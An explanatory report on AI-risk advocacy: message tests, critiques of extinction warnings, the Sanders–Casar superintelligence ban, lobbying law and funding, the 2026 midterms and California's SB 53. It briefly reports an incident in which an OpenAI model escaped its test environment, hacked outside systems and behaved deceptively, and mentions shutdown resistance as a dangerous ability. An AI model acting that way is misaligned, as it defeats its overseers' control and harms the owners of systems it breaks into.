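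Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement against everything people dislike about AI would become an "omnicause" and neglect the risk of extinction. A law against companion chatbots for children, for example, would leave companies free to build superintelligence. Leicht also worries that a badly run popular movement could damage the credibility experts now have with politicians.

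80,000 Hours advises advocates to tailor the message to each audience, because advocacy is mostly about finding shared interests. A senator who works on defence may care most about weapons, and a parent about chatbots. The risk is that people tell each other what they heard, which is why García Martínez gives every party the same message. Campaigners can safely change their examples and the order of their points, but if they tell one senator that they want safer chatbots and another that they want to halt AI development, at least one will feel misled.

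### What the message tests found

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least with the wording.

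This method ranks messages against one another, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also doesn't measure whether people act. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme might therefore produce few calls to Congress.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *The Day After*, the film about nuclear war that the Center for Humane Technology wanted to emulate, seems to be a counterexample. The researchers reply that viewers in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and many people remembered bombed cities. Campaigners had no comparable event to point to when Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test.

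By August 2026 campaigners could cite an incident, much less serious than extinction, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked outside systems and behaved deceptively. It is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how focus groups responded to a script about it. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

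In July, Engagious had tried a different script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced the warnings with the Hugging Face story. Most participants had not heard it, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed implausible to them. Engagious recommends describing present harms first, then the incident, then possible catastrophes, and finally specific laws.

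Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and called AI "dehumanizing" instead of saying it made people dumber. Any of these changes could have helped. Still, the result is a reason for campaigners to be careful about quoting company heads, a favourite tactic. ControlAI does this in the first sentence of its British statement, which many MPs have signed, but conservative American voters may be less impressed.

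Participants supported the six policies in the script, including pre-release tests and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign that wants only those policies may not need to mention extinction, but one that wants to ban superintelligence has to explain why tests and a kill switch would not be enough.

In Britain, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights tested five policy messages for *UK Compass*. The most persuasive named somebody responsible, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a plan did well at first, but people liked them much less on reflection. Campaigners can also use this structure in messages about extinction, by naming the companies, describing how people could lose control of AI and asking for a particular law.

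A hopeful message may still help if it includes a solution. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about extinction raised people's sense of the risk most. A hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly by convincing people that regulation could work. The message that raises the most concern may therefore not win the most support for a law.

A longer explanation may achieve more than any short message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered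 theirs and none raised it. The attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, so most voters would probably react differently.

Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people about AI, and 57% said it was moving too fast. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that opposes much AI regulation, objects that the research was meant to find messages that increase support for Democrats. This objection matters for AI campaigners because a message that wins votes for one party could reduce the other party's support for a bill.

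### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think talk of extinction does harm even when it persuades people. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) calls company heads' warnings a "misdirection play" that hides their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps them avoid government oversight. The company heads ask for national or global rules, which take years to agree, when they could slow down their own companies now. Barrett would address fears of extinction by starting with rules against dangers people already face, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. These rules would also prepare governments for drastic action later if necessary.

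Barrett criticises company heads, not campaigners, and many campaigners would agree that the companies should do more. They would add, as Tristan Harris does, that a company that slowed down alone would lose to its rivals. But campaigns that quote company heads as experts also spread the warnings Barrett distrusts.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. Participants saw five news headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a comparison group saw none. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

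Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment showed no such drop. Its participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

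*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result as evidence that one worry about AI does not usually crowd out another. García Martínez's experience in Parliament is consistent with this, since sexualised deepfakes made some politicians more willing to look into AI generally. But Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs just after people had read a few headlines, and did not test effects on newspaper coverage, project funding or how legislators spend their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats these as open questions. Parliamentary time is limited, so a debate on superintelligence could displace one on deepfakes even if voters care about both.

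Some people see extinction warnings as competing with other causes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and 26% disagreed. Of those who disagreed, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, and many mentioned climate change. They objected to ranking AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is different from saying that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms.

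### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Another criticism is that talk of extinction is good advertising, because a system powerful enough to end the world also sounds capable of useful business work. Barrett cites the journalist Brian Merchant's idea of "doom marketing", in which executives exaggerate their products' power for good and ill to attract investors and customers.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the investment. It argues that ChatGPT, rather than worry about extinction, attracted money to generative AI, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry. But it also concedes that executives who resist regulation and propose to regulate themselves could distract people from present harms.

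Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* warned a wide audience about extinction. According to Transformer, it also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. The researcher Daniel Filan has compared this to a world in which people very worried about climate change founded the three biggest oil companies. Warnings can evidently persuade people to build a dangerous technology before somebody less careful does, which gives campaigners a reason to attach a clear request to every warning.

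Campaigners' best reply to the charge that extinction warnings advertise AI is to point to what they ask for. A ban on superintelligence would stop work on which AI companies have staked their futures, so the demand is hard to explain as advertising for them. This reply is weaker for the 2023 statement, which company heads could sign without giving anything up.

### The case against slowing down

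Daniel Castro argues in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (Center for Data Innovation) that campaigners want to accept a real loss to avoid a speculative danger. He was responding to Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%. Castro says no such number has an empirical basis, because no AI has ever tried to exterminate humanity, so there is no record from which to calculate how often one would.

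Castro adds that extinction requires a long chain of events. AI would have to become much more capable, acquire goals that conflict with people's interests, and gain enough independence and resources to pursue them. People would have to fail to notice or contain it, and it would have to overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers have seen parts of this chain in controlled settings, but Castro sees little evidence that all of it will happen. Past fears that tiny self-replicating machines would consume the world, or that a particle collider would create a black hole, did not come true.

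Castro is right that 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and campaigners who quote it should say so. But the lack of a recorded extinction does not make the risk small, since nobody would be left to record one. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, argues that the bigger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before discussing it. That justifies research and debate, but campaigners need a further argument to justify a ban, such as that developers cannot yet show they can control what they are building.

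Slowing AI development would have drawbacks even if the danger is real. The Center for Data Innovation points out that more capable AI could help researchers find security flaws, test safeguards, understand how models work and develop medicines. ControlAI replies that work on specialised AI could continue under a ban on superintelligence. That would preserve only some of these benefits, because safety researchers also use general-purpose models. A broad pause like the one PauseAI proposes would lose more of them.

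The conservative and liberal participants in Engagious' groups were unmoved by an optimistic script about health, food and economic growth. This suggests that opponents of regulation need better messages, but the benefits may be real even if voters don't believe in them.

### Rules that can pass or a ban that cannot

A campaign also has to decide how much to ask for. 80,000 Hours tells advocates to accept incremental progress, and California's SB 53 passed after a more demanding bill failed. A modest law can create an office, a reporting duty or a definition that later laws build on. But a company can obey a transparency law and still build superintelligence, and legislators may feel they have dealt with AI.

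García Martínez suggests deciding in advance what is essential. Someone who wants a price on carbon, for example, might prefer a tax but accept tradable permits, because permits also set a price. For ControlAI, the ban is essential, but the regulator and the penalty are negotiable. A liability law would give the Center for Humane Technology much of what it wants.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. One proposal would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

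| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Most voters would apparently accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules, but would much rather have standards. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Campaigners sometimes treat such agreement as support for a ban, but many of those who agreed must also have preferred standards, perhaps because they expect standards to keep AI under control.

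Voters may be more open to international rules than politicians assume. In a seven-country experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people on average preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international regulation to national regulation. But preferring one kind of rule to another doesn't mean they would vote for a candidate who supported it.

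### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried the ambitious approach in Congress on 23 September 2026 with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written its rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

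The department would monitor frontier AI throughout its life, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". Individuals would face prison terms, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The US government would also have to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

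Several employees of AI companies supported the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not take the gamble. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the bill as the work of people who don't understand AI, although their colleagues may not share their views.

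The bill also attracted groups from outside AI safety. In the form letter on Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the environmental group cites a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity, then complains about "dirty AI data centers". Constituents who send it use both extinction and present harms to support the same request. Leicht worries about losing extinction along the way, but this request avoids that problem because the bill deals with superintelligence directly.

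Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported majority support for the bill two weeks before its introduction. But the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many of those voters would support mandatory standards instead if a rival bill offered them.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is its weakest part. Because it covers any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, a prosecutor could argue that the best models already qualify. The bill would then ban products people use now. It also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what campaigners fear but harder to test.

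Resistbot's petition to Congress, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, acknowledges that the boundary of superintelligence is vague. It cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that laws often regulate categories that experts have to interpret, and it argues that proof of superintelligence might come too late. This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, but it does not help a developer who needs to know whether today's model is legal, especially when a mistake could mean prison.

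Some voters will also ask why the United States should stop if China does not. Sanders and Casar would pursue a worldwide ban, but their summary does not make the American ban conditional on one. In Engagious' groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Campaigners speaking to them might do better to start with the agreement than with the domestic ban.

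Cappelletti reported that the bill had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, where members had struggled to agree on even milder rules. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight. Any bill that has not become law expires when this Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters would have to introduce it again.

Sanders had the more immediate aim of getting candidates to "start talking about it now", according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). A bill can achieve that without becoming law, because reporters and voters can ask candidates whether they support it. The bill may not make milder bills look more reasonable, judging by the experiments on radical groups. Both sponsors are leading progressives, so campaigners who want votes from both parties would need a Republican sponsor for the next version.

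## Who pays for the campaigns, and what may they spend it on?

Most of the money for AI-risk campaigns comes from people who made fortunes in technology. In the 2026 American elections, much of it also came from Anthropic, one of the companies the campaigners want regulated. A group's legal form determines how it may spend donations. An American charity may spend a limited sum on lobbying and nothing on helping candidates, so groups that want to do more set up separate organisations.

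### What an American charity may spend

The Center for Humane Technology and the Center for AI Safety are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so their donors can deduct gifts from their taxable income. Such charities may not support or oppose candidates, according to *Limitations on Lobbying Activities* (2000), a guide by the law firm Venable. They may lobby, and most well-informed charities that do so use a one-page form to opt in to the sliding scale of spending limits in section 501(h).

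The scale lets a charity spend 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget on lobbying, and a smaller share of each further slice. Political Law Briefing (2026) gives the upper rates. A charity that spends $3 million a year on its charitable work would calculate its limit like this:

| Part of the budget | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
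| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $1.5 million | 5% | $75,000 |
| Total: $3 million | | $300,000 |

The charity may spend at most a quarter of its $300,000 limit, or $75,000, on grassroots lobbying, such as asking the public to write to legislators. It could spend the whole $300,000 on sending staff to meet legislators. If it spent $400,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $100,000, or $25,000. A charity that repeatedly goes far over the limit can lose its tax exemption.

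A US charity under the expenditure test may spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying, according to *Measuring lobbying activity*, from the US tax authority (the IRS). A charity with a budget of $17 million reaches that ceiling, and one with $100 million has the same limit. Either may spend up to $250,000 of that on grassroots lobbying, which would not pay for much television advertising. Charities may spend as much as they like on advertisements that warn people about AI without asking them to support a particular law. This gives them a reason to keep their requests general, as the Center for Humane Technology does when it asks people to demand action on AI without naming a bill.

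Volunteers are valuable under section 501(h) because only spending counts towards the lobbying limit. A charity that has not opted in to 501(h) must follow a vaguer rule, that lobbying be an "insubstantial" part of its activities, including its volunteers' work. Alliance for Justice's *Public Charities Can Lobby* (2018) reports that most tax advisers consider 3–5% of a charity's activities safe. For the charity in the example, that would be roughly $90,000 to $150,000 worth of work, at most half of what it could spend on lobbying if it opted in.

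### Adding a second organisation

A 501(c)(4) non-profit may spend all its money on lobbying that serves its purpose. If the $3 million charity had a 501(c)(4) partner with $1 million, the partner could spend all of it on asking the public to contact Congress, about 13 times what the charity could spend. The partner could also spend some money on supporting candidates, as long as elections were not its main activity.

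Donors cannot deduct gifts to a 501(c)(4), and many foundations cannot or will not give to one. But a 501(c)(4) usually doesn't have to name its donors, which appeals to some donors. Critics call election spending by such groups "dark money".

Only a super PAC may take unlimited donations and spend all of them on electing or defeating candidates. It must name its donors, and it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. If a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the super PAC must name the 501(c)(4) in its filings, not the people who funded it.

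The Center for AI Safety, a charity, pays for research, public statements and a newsletter. Its partner, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies Congress and was one of the groups behind California's SB 1047. The charity may give money to the Action Fund, but any of that money spent on lobbying counts towards the charity's own lobbying limit. After the midterms, the Center's newsletter described the results as a success for supporters of AI regulation (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*). As a charity, the Center could not have asked readers before the vote to help bring about those results.

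No formula limits how much British charities may spend on campaigning. They may campaign for a change in the law that furthers their charitable purpose, but may not exist mainly to change the law or support a party. A group that is not a charity can lobby as much as it likes. Any organisation, charity or not, had to notify the Electoral Commission if it spent more than £10,000 in the year before the 2024 general election on campaigning that voters could reasonably see as intended to influence their choice. A campaign praising MPs who supported a ban on superintelligence could fall under such a rule even if it never told anyone how to vote.

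### The main donors

The Future of Life Institute got most of its wealth from one gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper. The Institute has since been able to fund other campaigners, including Encode AI.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been a major funder of AI safety research and of 80,000 Hours, but has published few grants to groups that mainly lobby, one of which is Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has been more willing to pay for lobbying. It has supported Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Center for AI Policy.

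Lobbying has received only a small part of the money for AI safety. In 2025 a former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety, went to groups that lobby. The employee worked from published grants and thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%.

AI-safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 races by mid-October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The donors included employees of AI companies, such as OpenAI's Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who also supported the bill to ban superintelligence. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to related super PACs.

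### Does the money come from too few people?

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a tiny group of companies and investors is drowning out everyone else in the debate about AI. By its count, AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. That total includes money from Anthropic as well as from people who oppose regulation, so a voter who dislikes billionaires choosing AI policy has reason to object to both.

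Some donors also have a financial interest in AI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and some people in the effective altruism community suspect that such ties make funders reluctant to fund efforts to pressure AI companies. Others say the funders are sincere but tend to trust responsible companies more than campaigners do. Both explanations fit the same pattern of grants, so the grants aren't evidence for one over the other.

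Anthropic's own gift raises a more direct question of self-interest. Strict rules might cost it money, but a company worth close to $1 trillion can afford lawyers and safety tests more easily than a small rival can. Opponents of regulation say rules protect the biggest companies in this way. Their objection is reasonable when a law applies to every developer, but weaker for laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover only the largest.

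Donors reply that they are correcting an imbalance. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a group of super PACs that opposes strict regulation. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich and "ruthless" organisation was ready to attack them. This is a fair defence of giving to a candidate who already wants regulation, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a few donors decide which candidates and campaigns can afford to be heard.

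The groups do not all depend on the same donors. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC and 501(c)(4) that launched in June 2026, gets money from technology workers and teachers' unions. Blavity reported that the group had raised about $5 million by its launch and planned to raise at least another $15 million in the following months. By October it had $11.7 million from this broader set of donors, less than a third of what Anthropic alone gave to Public First Action.

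### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center for AI Policy, a 501(c)(4) in Washington, asked Congress to require licences for the most powerful AI systems. In about two years it held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to change draft bills, in one case to give a proposed safety office more powers. In 2025 its director, Jason Green-Lowe, announced that it would close within 30 days unless it found new funding. He said it had been unable to get money from traditional donors, and warned that closing would damage its relationships with Congress.

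The Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. It said it would need about $150,000 a month, for at least six months, to restart. A charity with that budget, $1.8 million a year, could legally have spent only $240,000 of it on lobbying, which helps explain why the Center was not a charity. But as a 501(c)(4), it could not offer donors a tax deduction.

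Former staff partly blame the funders. Some funders worried that a weak group would use up the little time congressional offices have for AI, or that lobbying would turn AI into a party issue or help pass a bad law. Bad lobbying can do more harm than an unsuccessful research project, which only wastes money. By the former employee's count, big funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as people with advocacy experience, and they may have preferred the kind of work they knew.

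The Center also had internal problems. It hired too quickly and put people in jobs that did not suit them. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The same former employee first thought funders opposed lobbying in general. After talking to people who knew the funders, the employee gave more weight to the Center's mistakes and conceded that nobody really knew how much the Center had achieved.

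The Center's closure therefore does not prove that donors refused to pay for lobbying. Other lobbying groups kept their funding, but most of them asked lawmakers for less, and the former employee thought no remaining American group was drafting laws strong enough to reduce the risk substantially. The Center wanted $900,000 to fund six months of work. In 2026 Public First spent about $15 million on one congressional candidate, enough to run the Center for more than eight years at that rate.

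### Lobbying by companies

Companies that lobby have no spending limit like the one for charities. They can employ as many lobbyists as they can afford, including former congressional staff who know the people they need to persuade. They can also set up ordinary political action committees, which may give limited sums directly to candidates. The committees of Google, Amazon and Microsoft gave a combined $2.3 million to campaigns in the 2026 elections, and Anthropic's gave $62,000, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*.

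AI companies and their leaders also gave money for Donald Trump's second inauguration. Campaign Legal Center argues that their spending on the new administration bought influence over policy. The companies got much of what they wanted, but the timing alone cannot show that their spending was the reason. In July 2024, before Trump won, the Republican platform had already promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

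In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings for AI companies and their allies, and about one for ControlAI. This compares a whole industry with a single small organisation. A fairer comparison would give the number of meetings per company, or add up the meetings of every group that campaigns on AI risk.

The subject of the meetings also matters. A company might meet a minister about AI because it wants to build a data centre, train civil servants or sell software to the health service, and regulation may not come up. ControlAI asks for one thing, so its single meeting was presumably about superintelligence.

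ControlAI has also concentrated on Parliament. Government departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but backbench MPs and peers don't have to publish theirs. The count of 530 therefore leaves out most of ControlAI's meetings, along with any that companies held with the same backbenchers. Companies see ministers more often, but the count exaggerates their advantage.

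### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future launched with about $100 million in August 2025, two months after the Center for AI Policy stopped most of its work. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that would override state laws on AI. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, but he withdrew a planned second gift of that size, partly because OpenAI employees objected.

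Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First to support candidates who want stronger rules. Both networks have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table combines PaidForPolitics' figures up to 11 November with results from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| Network | Main donors | Money | Results in November |
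|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Spent $36.0 million on candidates | Lost its competitive races, won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Spent $26.8 million on candidates | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers, teachers' unions | Raised $11.7 million by October | All five candidates it opposed lost |

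The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran in June's nine-candidate Democratic primary for Congress. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes how he campaigned partly on his willingness to stand up to Leading the Future's donors. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million and Guardrails Alliance $250,000 supporting him.

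Bores came second, although his supporters had spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Public First had spent more than half of its candidate money on supporting him. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had kept one author of an AI law out of Congress without getting an ally in his place. It may have hoped that other politicians would see what happened to Bores and avoid the subject.

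*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Among competitive races, it spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate, with estimates ranging from $2.3 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the election.

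Win rates can be misleading when super PACs back candidates who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes this as a way to earn politicians' loyalty and improve a network's record. PaidForPolitics calculates that 69% of Leading the Future's general-election spending in decided races backed the winner, compared with 77% for Public First. But Public First's figure covers only $1.1 million, and most of its money had gone into primaries.

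The most notable winner Public First backed was Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 53 and will now sit in Congress. It also backed Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who defeated a sitting Republican in Colorado. Among the Republicans it backed, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska held his seat, but candidates in Texas, Alabama and Florida lost. Public First has tried to win allies in both parties, but so far most of them are Democrats.

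Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, tried to make it politically risky to side with the AI industry. Gage counts all 11 of their targets as defeated, but this includes Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so at most ten different people lost. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House. As Gage warns, the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing to the Democrats.

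That swing can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California whom Guardrails Alliance also opposed. But one race isn't enough to show that the group's strategy works. Some Democrats had criticised it for attacking members of their party, because the attacks might help elect Republicans who were less likely to regulate AI.

For the whole election, Gage puts spending at $27.9 million by super PACs on the industry's side and $44.4 million by those that want stronger rules. The industry figure seems to leave out what Leading the Future spent against Bores. PaidForPolitics reports the same $27.9 million as spending in support of candidates, and lists another $8.2 million spent against them. Adding that brings the industry's side to about $36 million and the combined total to about $80 million, close to the $79 million in White's separate tally. On these figures, supporters of regulation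 spent more on candidates than their opponents did, even though Leading the Future began with a much larger reserve than most of the groups supporting regulation.

Writing for Transformer the day after the vote, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the safety super PACs had "won big" while the industry's had failed. Hashim added that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. The clearest result came in 41 local votes on data centres, 40 of which went against the industry. People who voted against a data centre may have been worried about electricity bills or noise without ever having thought about superintelligence.

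In one poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. This does not necessarily contradict Hashim, because voters could name several factors, and more of them named government corruption and the cost of living, as Hiscott and Hendrycks point out. A Democrat who was always going to vote for Andrews could sincerely call data centres a major factor. To know whether AI changed the result, a pollster would have to find people who would have voted for Graham if AI had not been an issue.

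The spending may affect members of Congress even if it swayed few voters, because a super PAC has power over politicians it never attacks as long as they believe it could end their careers. Hashim expects Congress to be less afraid of Leading the Future after its defeats, which would make it easier for members to vote for strong AI laws. Leading the Future says it will be back in 2028.

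## Which laws and decisions have the campaigns influenced?

Campaign groups helped pass AI safety laws in California and New York and stop Congress from overriding such laws. They may also have helped keep OpenAI under the formal control of a non-profit. The evidence of their influence is strongest in California, where campaigners helped negotiate the text. In the other cases, governors, attorneys general and legislators wanted much the same result for their own reasons, and had more power to get it.

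### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In California, an organisation that co-sponsors a bill can join the negotiations over its wording. Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action did this for SB 1047 in 2024. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours that her group also recruited unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support. Encode had once relied on school and college volunteers to call members of Congress, but decided the results did not justify the effort.

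SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan before training began, a way to shut the model down, and an outside auditor. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine for a first offence would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, which comes to at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

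The technology industry was divided over the bill. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it, though he described this as a "tough call". Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic pressed for amendments so that a developer would face punishment only if its model harmed the public, then declined to explicitly support or oppose the amended bill. Technology trade groups fought the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, shared their concerns. The legislature still passed it with broad support.

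Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with experts on another approach.

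The panel Newsom appointed included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court. Its June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting. Wiener had already introduced SB 53, and in July he wrote much of the panel's advice into it, according to Encode AI (2025). Encode co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project.

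The co-sponsors then had to make large concessions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes that Wiener accepted to satisfy opponents. He removed whistleblower protection for contractors and a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and he cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The strictest duties now apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. For a company at that threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

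These concessions suggest that the veto message is a poor guide to why SB 1047 failed. Newsom had complained that the bill covered only the biggest models, yet the law he signed a year later has the same threshold for computing power and adds one for revenue. The new law omits SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on unsafe releases, all of which would have raised developers' costs. Newsom could reply that a narrow scope matters less when a law mostly requires companies to publish information, and that California must now review the law's definitions every year.

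Industry opposition was weaker the second time. Anthropic supported SB 53 and Meta called it "a positive step", although trade groups representing some big AI companies still asked Newsom to veto it, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Revanur concedes this "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". New models that could reason through problems had already made legislators in Sacramento more anxious about AI, and the panel had given Newsom a version he could sign.

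Revanur replies that the earlier campaign made the later one much easier, because SB 1047 introduced legislators to the idea of regulating frontier AI, built a coalition and led Newsom to appoint the panel. This is convincing, because Newsom appointed the panel in response to the bill he had vetoed. But it is hard to separate the campaigners' contribution from Wiener's, since he wrote both bills and might have found other allies.

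Revanur says Encode also fought to keep the law's coverage of models that companies use internally but have not released, when some in the industry wanted to remove it. The committee's analysis confirms part of this. The provision survived, and large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, but it was weakened when Wiener agreed to keep those summaries confidential. Only people involved in the talks have described who saved the provision, but a small change that a group can trace through successive drafts is better evidence of influence than a general claim to have passed a law.

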